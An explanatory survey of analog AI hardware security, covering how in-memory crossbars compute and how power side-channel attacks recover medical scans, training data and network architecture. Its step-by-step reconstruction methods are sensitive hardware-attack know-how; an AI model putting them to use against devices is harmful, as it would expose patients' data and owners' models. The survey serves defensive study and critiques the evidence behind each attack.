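# Security of Analog AI Hardware: Physical Attacks, Digital Attacks and How They Combine

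## How analog AI hardware computes and what can be attacked

Analog AI hardware performs a neural network's arithmetic with physical quantities such as voltage, current, electric charge or light, whereas an ordinary processor uses logic gates that switch between 0 and 1. Most of it does analog in-memory computing, which means it multiplies and adds inside the memory that holds the network's weights, the numbers learned in training. Security researchers study whether an outsider can read private data or weights out of this hardware, make it compute incorrectly, or tamper with it before it reaches its buyer.

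Analog AI hardware is built to save energy. *Physical Security of Emerging AI Hardware Accelerators* (Sapui, 2026) cites analyses in which fetching one number from a separate memory chip uses 100 to 500 times as much energy as the calculation that needs it, and a large network has billions of weights to fetch. An analog array avoids these fetches by computing where the weights are stored. Sapui is concerned about this same feature because designers of secure hardware have long relied on the separation of memory and logic in conventional chips, whereas in an analog array the supply current depends directly on the weights.

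### Multiplying and adding in a crossbar

A layer of a neural network mostly multiplies a list of inputs by a table of weights. A crossbar does this with a grid of wires and a memory cell at every crossing. Each cell's conductance, a measure of how easily it passes current, represents one weight. The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows.

Ohm's law does the multiplying: the current through a cell equals its conductance times the voltage across it. Kirchhoff's current law does the adding, because all the currents that flow into a column wire must flow out at its end. For column $j$ the result is

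$$I_j = \sum_i G_{ij} V_i$$

For example, a crossbar might have two rows and two columns, with 0.2 V on the first row and 0.1 V on the second. The cells in the first row have conductances of 50 and 10 microsiemens, and both cells in the second row have 20. The first column then carries 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 12 microamperes, and at the same time the second carries 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 4 microamperes. A grid of 512 by 512 cells does 262,144 multiplications in a single step, which is why the hardware is fast and saves energy.

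Several kinds of memory can serve as the cells. A memristor is a two-terminal device whose resistance depends on the voltage or current previously applied to it and persists when the power is off. Phase-change memory melts and recrystallises a tiny piece of material that conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a glass, with usable mixtures in between. In flash memory, trapped charge controls how much current a transistor passes.

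Real arrays need additions to the textbook design, partly because weights are often negative and a conductance cannot be. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM design that gives each weight two conductances, one that adds to the result and one that subtracts from it. The size of an input sets how long a fixed voltage of 200 millivolts stays on. Over that time, a circuit at the foot of each column accumulates the current by driving an oscillator whose frequency follows the current and counting the pulses. The result leaves the array as a digital number.

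### Charge, spikes, light, and the digital cousin

A charge-domain array adds charge on capacitors instead of current through resistive cells. *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro* (Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues, 2026) studies one that keeps its weights in SRAM, the fast memory used in ordinary digital chips. Each cell multiplies one bit of input by one bit of weight and drives a capacitor to 0.9 V for a product of +1, 0.45 V for 0, or 0 V for −1. The capacitors in a column share a wire, which settles at their average voltage. If three of four equal capacitors hold +1 and one holds −1, the wire settles at 0.675 V, halfway between the levels for 0 and +1, which correctly represents a sum of 2 out of a possible 4. The array processes multi-bit inputs one bit at a time. Gopalakrishnan (2025), a co-founder of the chip company EnCharge AI, argues that metal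 capacitors are far more precise than the transistors and resistive cells of current-based designs. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but Wilhelmstätter and colleagues also credit the approach with high linearity and resistance to noise. SRAM also affects security because it loses its weights when the power goes off, while a stolen chip with flash or phase-change cells still contains them.

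Spiking hardware runs networks whose neurons exchange brief pulses. In the most common model, a neuron adds up incoming pulses, slowly leaks the accumulated total, and fires when that total crosses a threshold. The timing or rate of firing carries the information. *Emerging Threats and Countermeasures in Neuromorphic Systems* (Sorrentino, Picek et al., 2026) surveys the security of this field and treats memristor crossbars as well suited to implementing the connections between such neurons. Spiking hardware can also be digital, as are Intel's Loihi and IBM's TrueNorth, two of the best-known spiking chips.

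Optical networks carry inputs as the strength of light beams in channels on a chip. They multiply using interferometers, each of which splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines the halves. The light leaves through two exits, and the share at the first is $\cos^2(\varphi/2)$, where $\varphi$ is the phase difference between the halves. That exit gets all the light when the halves meet in step and none when they meet half a wavelength out of step. A mesh of interferometers multiplies the inputs by a whole matrix as the light passes through, and detectors at the far side turn the result into current. The phases act as the weights. Designers often set them with tiny heaters, so stray heat can alter the computation.

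Digital in-memory computing also performs calculations beside the stored weights, but it uses logic gates. *TraceFormer*, by Siyadatzadeh, Mehrafrooz and colleagues, describes it as highly precise and immune to noise, but less dense and sometimes less energy-efficient than analog computing. Much of the security literature on "in-memory computing" concerns the digital kind, including some of the most practical defensive work, such as the protected chip design in *A Secure Digital In-Memory Compute Macro* by Ashok, Maji and colleagues (2024). Its results do not automatically apply to analog hardware. Power analysis of digital chips usually relies on counting how many bits are 1 or how many flip, and Sapui points out that neither count fits an analog column current, which varies continuously.

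### The system around the array

No analog array works alone. In a typical device the data take this route:

sensor → digital processor → DAC → analog array → ADC → digital post-processing

A digital processor scales and arranges data from a sensor, such as a camera or microphone, and a DAC (digital-to-analog converter) turns the numbers into signals for the array's rows. The array multiplies and adds, and an ADC (analog-to-digital converter) turns the column signals back into numbers. Digital circuits then apply the steps that an array cannot easily do, such as normalisation, before the cycle repeats for the next layer. The model itself reaches the array by a separate path, which has its own weaknesses. Storage holds a master copy of the model, software prepares it for the chip, and circuits write it into the cells.

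Designs differ in ways that matter to an attacker with a probe. The IBM design gives every column its own ADC. In the tile that Siyadatzadeh and colleagues describe, a switch connects the columns to a shared ADC one at a time, so all their results pass through a single point. Some arrays hardly need a DAC, because their inputs are single bits or pulse lengths.

Much of an analog AI chip is digital. Taner Ozcelik, chief executive of the analog chip company Mythic, says in *Mythic and Videantis* (Harold, 2026) that matrix multiplication is 95% of the problem and that something else must handle the remaining 5%. According to Mythic's *Breakthrough AI Inference at the edge*, every analog tile in the company's M1076 chip comes with a small processor, a vector engine, 64 kilobytes of SRAM and a network router.

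Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, calculates that EnCharge's EN100 delivers about 24 trillion operations per second per watt overall. The company's chief executive cites 150 for matrix multiplication alone in publicly reported chips. If the EN100's own arrays reach that figure, they use roughly a sixth of its power, and the rest goes to other components. An attacker who cannot interpret the analog part therefore still has plenty of conventional electronics to target.

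### What attackers want and what they can reach

An attacker may want to steal the inputs, which can include sensitive data such as medical scans. They may also want to steal the model, because good weights are expensive to train and a copy lets them test further attacks in private. Other attackers want to make the device give wrong answers, either on all inputs or on one chosen input, or to stop it from working.

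What they can do depends on access, and three levels cover most of the published work.

Physical possession is the most generous assumption about an attacker's access. It is fair more often for analog chips than for data-centre hardware, because analog chips are meant largely for cameras, cars, wearables and other devices outside guarded buildings. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues assume the attacker has a spare copy of the chip to take apart and study. The attacker then needs access only to the supply pins of the victim's chip, where they record a power trace, the supply current over time. Power use is the classic side channel, an unintended physical signal that reveals something about the computation.

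Software access means running a program on the same machine, or at least sending it inputs. An attacker with only this access cannot attach a probe but can sometimes use the machine itself to take measurements. Sorrentino and colleagues describe an attack, MERCURY, that remotely collected voltage fluctuations from a digital Nvidia accelerator design and used them to infer the structure of the neural network running on it.

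An attacker in the supply chain can alter the chip before the owner receives it. *ARMOR-IMC* (2026) combines this access with the first level. Its threat model (what an attacker is assumed to know, reach and want) includes an insider who manipulates fabrication to cause defects and an outsider who monitors total power use.

Attackers also differ in what they know, which is separate from what they can access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. How alarming a result is often depends on what it assumes about the attacker. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues, for example, give their attacker full control over the inputs of each analog tile. An authorised tester may well have that control, but someone who holds a picture in front of the camera directly controls only the first layer's inputs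 and can influence later layers only through what the earlier ones compute. Sorrentino and colleagues complain that studies of memory devices often report robustness without specifying the type of attacker.

### Where the arithmetic is inexact

A real array would not produce exactly the 12 and 4 microamperes of the worked example. Engineers call any departure from exact arithmetic a non-ideality, and four non-idealities come up often in arguments about security.

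Programming error is the difference between a cell's target conductance and its actual conductance after writing. In *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026) reduced this error on IBM's experimental cells by writing, reading back and correcting until each cell was within 2% of its target. The remaining error stays the same until the next write, so two chips loaded with the same model run slightly different networks.

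Read noise varies randomly each time the array computes, so the same chip gives slightly different outputs for the same input. *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing* (Lammie, Büchel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this recurring noise from noise that occurs once and stays fixed in the cells. An attacker can average out recurring noise by repeating a measurement. Averaging doesn't remove the fixed error, but an attacker who has that particular chip can in principle measure it.

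Drift is a slow fall in conductance after writing, typical of phase-change cells, whose glassy part goes on relaxing. The usual model is a power law:

$$G(t) = G(t_0)\,(t/t_0)^{-\nu}$$

Small differences in the exponent $\nu$ greatly change how much conductance a cell keeps over time. Syed and colleagues measured a median $\nu$ of 0.006 in one version of their new cell. By the formula, such a cell would after a year keep about 90% of the conductance it had at one second, compared with 18% for a cell with an exponent of 0.1.

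The fourth is temperature dependence. Syed and colleagues measured an activation energy of 0.29 electronvolts for the glassy phase-change material in their cells, which implies that warming it from 25 to 35 °C raises its conductance by about 44%. They added a thin carbon film that carries much of the reading current, which brought the cells close to the film's activation energy of 0.10 electronvolts, or about a 13% rise over the same ten degrees. Their array computed with more than 5 bits of effective precision, compared with the 3 to 4 bits they report as typical. However, it had only ten by eight positions, and larger arrays have longer wires.

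Each wire has some resistance and loses a little voltage along its length, by an amount that depends on every other input and weight in play. Luquin and colleagues found this to be the most significant circuit error in their simulated design. The error looks like noise, but the weights and inputs completely determine it. Anyone with a good enough model of the chip could therefore predict it, which weakens the case for relying on "analog noise" as a protection.

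### Three grades of evidence

Most published attacks on analog hardware have not been run on an analog chip, and some are simulations. *PowerGAN* (2023), which tries to reconstruct a user's inputs from power traces, simulates a system in 28-nanometre technology, and *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* (2022) takes its traces from a power simulator. A simulation can show that a signal exists in principle and which circuit it comes from. However, it contains only the noise its designers include, a limitation that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues criticize in earlier work on resistive memory.

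Other studies use substitute hardware, often an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure after manufacture. *TraceFormer*, for example, targets the ADC of an analog tile. It implemented the digital half of an ADC on an FPGA and used a small microcontroller to generate the pulses that the analog half would have supplied. The power measurements were real, with real noise, but the set-up had no array and no weights stored in cells. The experiment therefore supports the claim that this type of ADC leaks its output. It does not show that an attacker could use the leak to recover the weights of a working chip, which remains a theoretical argument.

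Measurements on fabricated analog chips are the strongest kind of evidence and the rarest. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues describe their measurements as the first power side-channel analysis of such hardware. Lammie and colleagues tested misleading inputs on a fabricated phase-change chip whose tiles have 256 by 256 cells, with four phase-change devices in each cell. Even this experiment covered only part of a system, because the chip did the multiplications while the network's auxiliary steps ran separately in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

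The words "real hardware" in an abstract may refer to something other than an analog AI array. Sapui's thesis includes work on a physical magnetic memory, but that work targets an encryption key stored next to a conventional processor, and the chapter on analog arrays uses simulation.

### Laboratory chips and products in late 2026

Few analog AI chips are on sale, and it can be hard to tell which are available and which are only planned. Mythic has the best claim to selling one. It lists the M1076, a flash-based chip rated at up to 25 trillion operations per second, and two plug-in cards. Mythic's *Changing the world, not the planet* calls the company's technology "operational, proven, and available today" and invites customers to evaluate a system named M1. The same page mentions silicon in 30 million vehicles, but those are digital processors from Videantis, a German firm that Mythic says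 it acquired in January 2026, so the figure doesn't show how many analog chips are in use. Mythic's figure of 120 trillion operations per second per watt is for a coming generation, for which it chose new memory cells in March, according to Microchip's *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026).

EnCharge announced the EN100, a charge-domain chip for laptops and workstations, in May 2025. In November 2026 Peddie found early-access rounds but no published price, shipment figures, customers or benchmarks, and classed the chip as pre-volume. TetraMem is at an earlier stage. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has just sent the design of its 12-nanometre MLX300 for manufacture, and that an earlier chip, the MLX200, has passed validation in silicon.

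The Chinese company Anatrix has tested an analog chip that solves matrix equations in under 100 nanoseconds, according to Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* (2026). Solving these equations is useful in training and robotics, and is related to but different from the layer-by-layer multiplication described above. In November, Weebit Nano, a maker of resistive memory, showed an in-memory computing board that *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) describes as a tool for AI researchers.

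IBM's phase-change chips and the charge-domain array that Wilhelmstätter and colleagues measured are laboratory devices. The array is a test circuit of 275 by 238 micrometres.

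## Recovering private inputs and training data

Input recovery means working out what data a device has processed, such as the scan a medical monitor has just classified. Recovering a scan exposes the patient, while model theft harms the company that trained the model. A related attack, model inversion, uses a trained network to infer what its training data looked like.

### Why power depends on the data

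A cell turns electrical power into heat at a rate equal to the voltage across it times the current through it. The current is itself conductance times voltage, so the power is conductance times voltage squared. In a typical crossbar, circuits at the foot of the columns hold every column at zero volts, and each cell therefore has its row's full voltage across it. The total over all the cells is

$$P = \sum_i \sum_j G_{ij} V_i^2 = \sum_i V_i^2 G_i$$

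where $G_i$ is the total conductance of row $i$. In the two-by-two crossbar from the earlier worked example, the rows have total conductances of 60 and 40 microsiemens and carry 0.2 and 0.1 V. The array consumes 0.04 × 60 + 0.01 × 40 = 2.8 microwatts. If the two inputs swap places, it consumes 2.2 microwatts. The weights are the same in both cases, so anyone who can measure the power can tell the two inputs apart.

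Merkel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Attacks on Single-Layer NVM Crossbar-Based Neural Networks*, derives the matching formula for the total current and includes the pairs of conductances that represent positive and negative weights. The two halves of a pair subtract in the result but add in the supply current, so negative weights do not cancel the signal. (An attacker who chooses the inputs can also use the formula in reverse, to learn about the weights.)

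A single power reading does not identify an input, because different inputs can consume the same power. The example crossbar would also consume 2.8 microwatts with 0 V on the first row and about 0.265 V on the second, and a real layer can have hundreds of rows, which allows many more such matches. But two common features of image-recognition hardware give the attacker many more readings.

One is that many arrays process multi-bit inputs one bit at a time. Each row then carries either 0 V or a fixed voltage $V$, and the power during bit $b$ is proportional to the total conductance of the rows whose bit is 1. An attacker can multiply each reading by the value of its bit and add them up:

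$$\sum_b 2^b P_b = V^2 \sum_i G_i x_i$$

The result is a sum of the actual input values $x_i$, each weighted by its row's conductance.

Convolution is the usual first step in an image-recognition network. The network slides a small window, often three by three pixels, across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. The attacker gets one weighted sum per position. The conductances that encode the weights are never negative, so each sum is a kind of local average of brightness. Arranged in a grid, the sums form a blurred copy of the picture. Attackers target the first layer because it is the only one that processes the picture itself.

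### An image recovered from a fabricated chip

Wilhelmstätter and colleagues tested this idea on their fabricated 28-nanometre charge-domain array, which has 256 rows and 32 columns of weights. Each weight has a sign and five other bits, which take up five physical columns, so the array computes 40,960 small products in every step. They used the array to run the convolutions of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, to classify MRI scans.

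The power formula above does not apply directly to a charge-domain array, because no steady current flows through its cells. The array's capacitors start each step at 0.45 V. An input bit of 0 sets every product in its row to zero, so the capacitors in that row stay at 0.45 V. An input bit of 1 pulls each capacitor in its row to 0.9 V or 0 V, unless the weight bit is zero. The supply therefore has to provide more charge when the input contains more 1s.

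The researchers recorded that current by putting a 10-ohm resistor in each of two supply lines, one at 0.45 V and one at 0.9 V. They amplified the voltage across each resistor, which is proportional to the current through it, and sampled it 25 billion times a second. The array receives 200 million one-bit input vectors a second, so each vector gets about 125 samples. An image with 8-bit pixels needs eight vectors at each window position, one for each bit.

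They then rebuilt the picture from each supply line separately, in three stages:

1. For each step, take the largest absolute value among the samples. Call it $a_{i,j}$ for position $i$ and bit $j$.
2. Rescale these peaks so that the smallest in the whole recording becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1: $\tilde a_{i,j} = (a_{i,j} - a_{\min})/(a_{\max} - a_{\min})$. This score estimates the share of 1s in the input.
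3. Combine the eight scores at each position into a brightness between 0 and 255: $b_i = \sum_{j=0}^{7} 2^j\, \tilde a_{i,j}$.

Suppose all the pixels in a window have a brightness of 200, which is 11001000 in binary. Three of the scores should be near 1 and the other five near 0, and the sum is 128 + 64 + 8 = 200. An error of 0.1 in the score for the top bit would shift the result by about 13 grey levels, while the same error in the lowest bit would shift it by only 0.1, so the attacker mainly needs good readings of the few highest bits.

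This simple attack uses no machine learning or example images, and the attacker does not need to know the weights.

The researchers scored the results with a structural similarity index, on which identical images score 1. The picture from the 0.9 V line scored 0.71 against the original scan, and the one from the 0.45 V line scored 0.68. When they ran the last stage on the true share of 1s in each input vector, as if the measurement had been perfect, the score was 0.92. The blurring built into the method therefore accounts for only 0.08 of the loss, and the remaining 0.21 to 0.24 comes from noise and from using peak current as a rough count of 1s.

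It is unclear how serious a score of 0.71 is. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues say the recovered pictures keep the characteristic structures of the scan, but they show only one scan. They also note that the scores are well above 0, but this is a weak comparison because any two brain scans share a rough outline and a dark background. A scan of a different person would probably score above 0 too, and the paper does not report how high. It also does not test whether a doctor could make a diagnosis from the recovered pictures.

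The attacker also needs to know the array's size and the order in which it processes bits, and needs access to the supply pins, all of which the experiment provided. In practice, they would also have to find where the first layer begins in the recording. On a commercial chip, the same pins might feed processors and memory as well as the array, and capacitors on the circuit board would smooth out fast changes in current. However, a determined attacker would use a better method than taking the largest sample.

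The claim by Wilhelmstätter and colleagues to be first seems right if it is limited to analog in-memory computing, since other researchers had already measured the power use of related chips. *Side Channel Attack on STTRAM Based Cache for Cryptographic Application* reports an attack on a commercial chip of MRAM, a magnetic memory, that recovered the correct encryption key in 15 traces, fewer than the 40 needed in simulation. But that chip only stored data, and the key passed through it during reads. Ashok and colleagues presented measurements of a protected in-memory computing chip in 2024, but their chip is digital. The survey by Sorrentino and colleagues also notes that no one had validated the first power attack on resistive in-memory computing on a fabricated chip.

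### Adding a trained image generator

*PowerGAN* (2023) had already predicted this kind of leak in simulation, for an array of resistive memory cells. The simulated chip ran U-Net, a network that outlines tumours in brain scans. The attack combines the power readings for the eight input bits with the same weighted sum to form one image from the array. It forms a second from the ADCs, whose energy use depends on the number they output. The array's image is sharper. Four ADCs take 32 rounds to convert the array's 128 columns, and the attack combines the rounds because noise would make them hard to separate.

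*PowerGAN* then adds random noise to both pictures, with a standard deviation of up to 20% of the largest value. At 20%, the brain is no longer visible in the power picture, which shows noise surrounded by the skull.

The attack reconstructs the brain scan with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a pair of noisy power pictures into a scan, and the discriminator classifies each patch of a scan as real or generated. Training used 3,143 scans and their simulated power pictures. Even at the 20% noise level, the generator's scans showed the tumour region and the large structures of the brain.

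However, part of each picture comes from what the generator has learned about brains in general. *PowerGAN* reports that at higher noise the output lacks some of the brain's folds and contains others that were not in the original. An attacker could not tell an invented fold from a real one. The paper evaluates its results by eye and gives no similarity scores, so nobody can compare them with the 0.71 from the fabricated chip. It also splits its scans at random into training and test sets. If neighbouring slices of one patient's brain ended up in both, the generator had already seen near-copies of its test images.

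The attacker in *PowerGAN* is also more capable in some ways than the one in the measured attack. They never see the network's weights, and in that sense need no knowledge of the network, as *PowerGAN* says. But they must be able to run brain scans they already have through a chip with those weights and record the power each time, because the generator has to learn how power consumption relates to the input image for that particular set of weights. They can wait for each input to finish before sending the next. They also measure individual tiles, the blocks into which the chip divides its arrays, either by etching away the protective layer or by holding an electromagnetic probe close to the surface. *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures* argues that this is feasible because most prototype tiles are around a millimetre across and resistive cells sit near the top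 of the chip. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues needed only the supply pins of a packaged chip.

According to the abstract, the attack works "after countermeasures are applied", but the only countermeasure tested is the added noise, which also represents ordinary measurement error. How much 20% noise protects the data depends on how often the victim's device processes the same data. If the device processes one scan 100 times with fresh noise each time, averaging cuts the noise to 2%, but if it processes the scan only once, the attacker has to rely on the generator. Noise therefore protects a private input better than it protects weights, which the chip reuses in every computation.

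### Inferring less than the whole input

An attacker could learn enough from the category a health monitor assigned to a reading, without recovering a picture.

Sapui, Pal and Tahoori, in *FlexSpy*, study this for spiking circuits on thin, flexible sheets, which designers intend for wearable monitors and similar devices. Such circuits use thin-film transistors and have little of the packaging and shielding that surrounds an ordinary chip. They also run slowly, with spikes that last milliseconds. The attacker puts a resistor of 1 to 10 ohms in the supply line and makes one recording. The supply current is roughly

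$$I(t) \approx I_{\text{idle}} + V \sum_i g_i s_i(t) + \text{brief charging currents} + \text{noise}$$

where $g_i$ is the conductance of connection $i$, $s_i(t)$ is its activity at that moment and $V$ is the voltage at the neuron's input during a spike. The sum closely resembles the one for a crossbar. Different inputs activate different connections, and while a group of connections is active the current sits at a higher level.

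The attacker has no signal marking when a spike begins, so they split the recording into windows at sudden changes in the current. They subtract the idle current from each window and average the rest. A classifier trained on labeled recordings then predicts the category of a new input.

In simulation, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random member of a category above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC fell to 0.85 at low supply voltage and 0.82 at high temperature. A similar analysis estimated how often each layer's neurons fired, with a cosine similarity of 0.93 between the estimated and true rates. Sapui's dissertation compares these spiking circuits with flexible recurrent ones, whose signals vary smoothly instead of in spikes. On the same data, the attacker's AUC was 0.82 for the recurrent circuits and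 0.90 for the spiking ones.

These figures may be optimistic for the attacker because the simulation records the current on the circuit's side of the capacitors that steady the supply. The dissertation gives a resistance of 6 to 10 kilohms and a capacitance of about 30 microfarads, which together smooth out changes over roughly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, far longer than a spike. An attacker measuring across a resistor on the battery's side would probably see a much flatter signal.

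Sapui and colleagues also simulate two defences. One randomly shifts the timing of spikes by up to 5%, so that recordings no longer line up. The other adds a small balancing current whenever a connection is active, which brings busy and idle periods closer together. To measure the effect, they calculate what fraction of the information about the secret an observer could get from one part of the circuit during one window. For the connections in the most revealing window, Sapui's dissertation gives these fractions:

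| Defence | Fraction of the information available |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| Random timing | 0.43 |
| Balancing current | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.17 |

Balancing accounts for most of the reduction in leakage, as expected when the leak is a difference in current level. Across six data sets, the two defences together cut leakage in the spiking circuits by 50% to 70%. They increase power by 7% to 9% and area by 3.5% to 5%, and lower accuracy by at most half a percentage point. These overheads are small, but the dissertation doesn't report how far the defences lower the classifier's AUC. A fraction of 0.17 is still well above zero, and an attacker who records many windows can combine them.

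Flexible circuits also provide a rare comparison between analog and digital versions of the same task. In *Side Channel Vulnerability Analysis of Flexible Neuromorphic Circuits*, Pal, Sapui and Tahoori simulate small classifiers with their weights built into the circuit and try to recover the inputs from power consumption. The success rate of attacks on the digital version levelled off at 70% to 85% after 4,000 to 5,000 traces. For the analog version, it rose more slowly at first but reached 90% to 95% after 8,000 to 9,000 traces. Pal and colleagues conclude that analog circuits are harder to attack with few traces but leak more to an attacker who can collect many.

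The comparison has several weaknesses. The researchers attacked the digital circuits with a standard correlation test and the analog ones with a trained neural network, so the higher final success rate for the analog circuits may reflect the stronger method. The paper also does not define how close a guess must be to count as a success when the input varies continuously. The researchers generated the analog traces from an assumed mathematical relationship between input and power, then added noise at a level they chose. A real attacker might find the attack harder, partly because the analog classifier for one data set uses 3.4 microwatts and its digital counterpart uses 72, which leaves much less current to measure.

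### Reconstructing the training data

An attacker who already has the model can carry out model inversion without power measurements. The attacker starts with a meaningless image and runs it through the network to get a score for some category, such as the digit 3. They calculate which small change to each pixel would raise that score, make the changes and repeat. After many rounds, the image contains features that the network associates with the category.

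This usually produces an image typical of the category, not a copy of any training image. A typical handwritten digit reveals little private information, but in a face-recognition network each category is one person, so a typical image is a likeness of someone whose photographs were in the training data.

Memristor conductances vary from cell to cell and from one reading to the next, which might hinder model inversion. Sorrentino, Covi and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Hardware-Aware Model Inversion in Memristive Spiking Neural Networks*. Their white-box attacker has the trained weights, the network's structure and the method for turning images into spikes.

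In a spiking network, a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a tiny change to a pixel usually changes nothing, and the attacker can't tell which way to adjust the pixel. The researchers replaced this all-or-nothing firing with a smooth approximation when calculating the adjustments. In each of 1,200 rounds, they simulated the chip 12 times with different noise and spikes, and averaged the results to reduce the effect of randomness.

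Ordinary device noise barely hindered the attack. For one digit, the reconstruction scored 0.368 for similarity when the network ran in software and 0.360 when it ran on the simulated memristors. The network's accuracy was also almost the same, at 96.3% and 95.9%. Running 12 simulations per round to cope with the randomness of the chip and the spikes took 456 seconds on a consumer graphics card, compared with 39 seconds for one. A single simulation per round still gave an average similarity score of 0.296, compared with 0.323 for 12.

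The researchers then disturbed the simulated chip in other ways. These are their averages for handwritten digits:

| Condition of the simulated chip | Accuracy | Similarity of reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary device noise only | 95.9% | 0.328 |
| Additional drift | 95.6% | 0.351 |
| Errors in stored bits | 73.0% | 0.406 |
| Strong noise in the weights | 78.9% | 0.211 |
| Shifted firing threshold | 70.2% | 0.498 |
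| Noisy firing threshold | 81.5% | 0.441 |
| Deleted spikes | 70.2% | 0.328 |

Only strong noise in the weights made the reconstructions worse, and it also reduced the network's accuracy by 17 percentage points, which few owners would accept. Shifting the firing threshold made the reconstructions about 50% more similar to the original data, while deleting spikes did the same damage to accuracy but left similarity unchanged. A manufacturer therefore can't judge how private a chip is from its classification accuracy.

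Deleting three-quarters of the spikes left the similarity score at exactly 0.328, and so did inserting false spikes. An unchanged score is odd, and it would be worth checking whether these disturbances affected the reconstruction process.

Sorrentino and colleagues compare each reconstruction with the closest image of the same digit among up to 200 test images, none of which the network trained on, and they calculate similarity over the whole image at once. A score of 0.498 here therefore measures something different from the 0.71 in the measured power attack, and comparing the two doesn't show which attack is worse.

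Whether the attacker has the trained weights matters more than any of these figures. An attacker who has them can run the network in software, without the chip's noise, and get the 0.368 reconstruction whatever condition the chip is in. Memristor noise could protect the training data only from an attacker who lacks the weights and has to work through the chip, and the study doesn't test that case.

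## Recovering the model's architecture and weights

Weights need protecting for privacy as well as for the money spent on training, because an attacker who has them can run model inversion in software. Some attackers want the model's architecture, which is the number of layers and their types and sizes, while others want the exact weights. An attacker who only wants to use or resell the model may need only a copy that works as well as the original, even if its weights differ.

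An attacker can make such a copy without a physical attack by sending the device many inputs, collecting its answers and training a new network on the pairs. According to *Survey of Security Issues in Memristor-based Machine Learning Accelerators for RF Analysis* (2023), this threatens any device that answers queries, and it can work remotely. Attaching probes therefore makes sense only if it produces a better copy, or a similar one with less data and training.

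### Reading the architecture from power traces

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of power analysis. In simple power analysis, the attacker reads patterns directly off a power trace, which can reveal where one layer ends and the next begins. Recovering weights usually takes differential power analysis, a statistical comparison of many traces.

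A University of Michigan team applied the simple kind to a simulated analog chip in *Side-channel attack analysis on in-memory computing architectures*. Each tile has 128 rows and 128 columns of resistive cells. A weight has eight bits and a cell can hold four, so each weight needs two cells for positive values and two for negative values. The attacker knows the design of the tiles but not the network. They can wait for the chip to finish one input before sending the next, and they can measure every tile separately.

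Each one-bit input produces a recognizable sequence in a tile's power trace. Current surges into the array, stays steady for a few nanoseconds, and then fluctuates rapidly while the ADCs work. The simulated chip used 23 tiles to classify colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the team inferred the network from them as follows:

1. Tiles that start at the same moment belong to the same layer, and their starting times give the order of the layers. The 23 tiles formed five layers.
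2. A fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, uses its table of weights once per image. A convolutional layer uses it once at each window position. Two layers were convolutional and three were fully connected.
3. The time spent on conversion gives the number of outputs. A full tile has 64 output currents, one for each positive and negative pair of columns, and four ADCs, so it needs 16 rounds. The first fully connected layer was four tiles wide, and its last tiles finished after 12 rounds, which means they used 96 columns. The layer therefore has (3 × 128 + 96) / 4 = 120 outputs.
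4. In the first convolutional layer, the number of window positions gives the size of the window. A window $K$ pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time fits into a 32-pixel row at $32 - K + 1$ positions. The output was 28 wide, so $K$ is 5.
5. In later convolutional layers, the average power of a tile shows how many of its rows are in use. That number depends on the window size.

The last step was tested on an easy case. The second convolutional layer received six grids of numbers from the first, so a window $K$ pixels wide needed $6K^2$ rows. The layer occupied two tiles, so the width had to be five or six. A width of five would use 22 rows of the second tile and a width of six would use 88, which should make a large difference to the power. The team's calculation gave the correct width, five, for every image they show.

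They also inferred that there was a pooling step, which reduces each two-by-two block to one number, between the two convolutional layers. The first layer produces a 28-by-28 grid, but the second needs a 14-by-14 grid if its window moves one position at a time. Pooling would explain the difference. A window that moved three positions at a time could also explain it, but a delay before the second layer started pointed to pooling.

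The result was LeNet, a small, early image-recognition network, and it matched the model on the simulated chip.

The attack needs fast and fairly clean measurements, mainly to count the conversions. At 10 billion samples a second, counting worked with random noise of 2 milliwatts standard deviation but failed in the fully connected layers at 3 milliwatts. At 200 million samples a second, it failed in those layers even without noise. Fully connected layers are harder because each runs only once per image, so the attacker has no repetitions to compare. Sampling speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Wilhelmstätter and colleagues sampled their fabricated array's supply current faster than either rate.

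Measuring each tile separately is a bigger assumption. An attacker measuring at the supply pins would see the total power of all the tiles. They might still notice one layer starting after another, but would find it much harder to count the conversions in a single tile. LeNet is also a simple chain of layers. Many later networks, such as ResNet-18, have shortcuts that carry data past some layers, and the attack has no step for finding these shortcuts.

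The architecture may not be much of a secret anyway. Many products use published designs and change only the weights.

### Why total power does not reveal single weights

The crossbar power formula from the discussion of private inputs also limits what an attacker can learn about weights. Suppose the attacker puts a voltage $V$ on row $i$ and leaves all the other rows at zero. The array then consumes

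$$P = V^2 G_i = V^2 \sum_j G_{ij}$$

Dividing the power by $V^2$ gives the total conductance of the row. In the two-by-two example, driving the first row at 0.2 V consumes 2.4 microwatts, which implies a total of 60 microsiemens. The row's two cells have conductances of 50 and 10 microsiemens, but a row with 30 and 30, or with 10 and 50, would consume the same power.

More elaborate inputs do not help, because the weights enter the formula only as row totals. A 128 by 128 array contains 16,384 conductances, but total power reveals only 128 row totals, however many measurements the attacker makes. The attacker also cannot recover a weight's sign from total power, because swapping the positive and negative conductances of a pair leaves the supply current unchanged.

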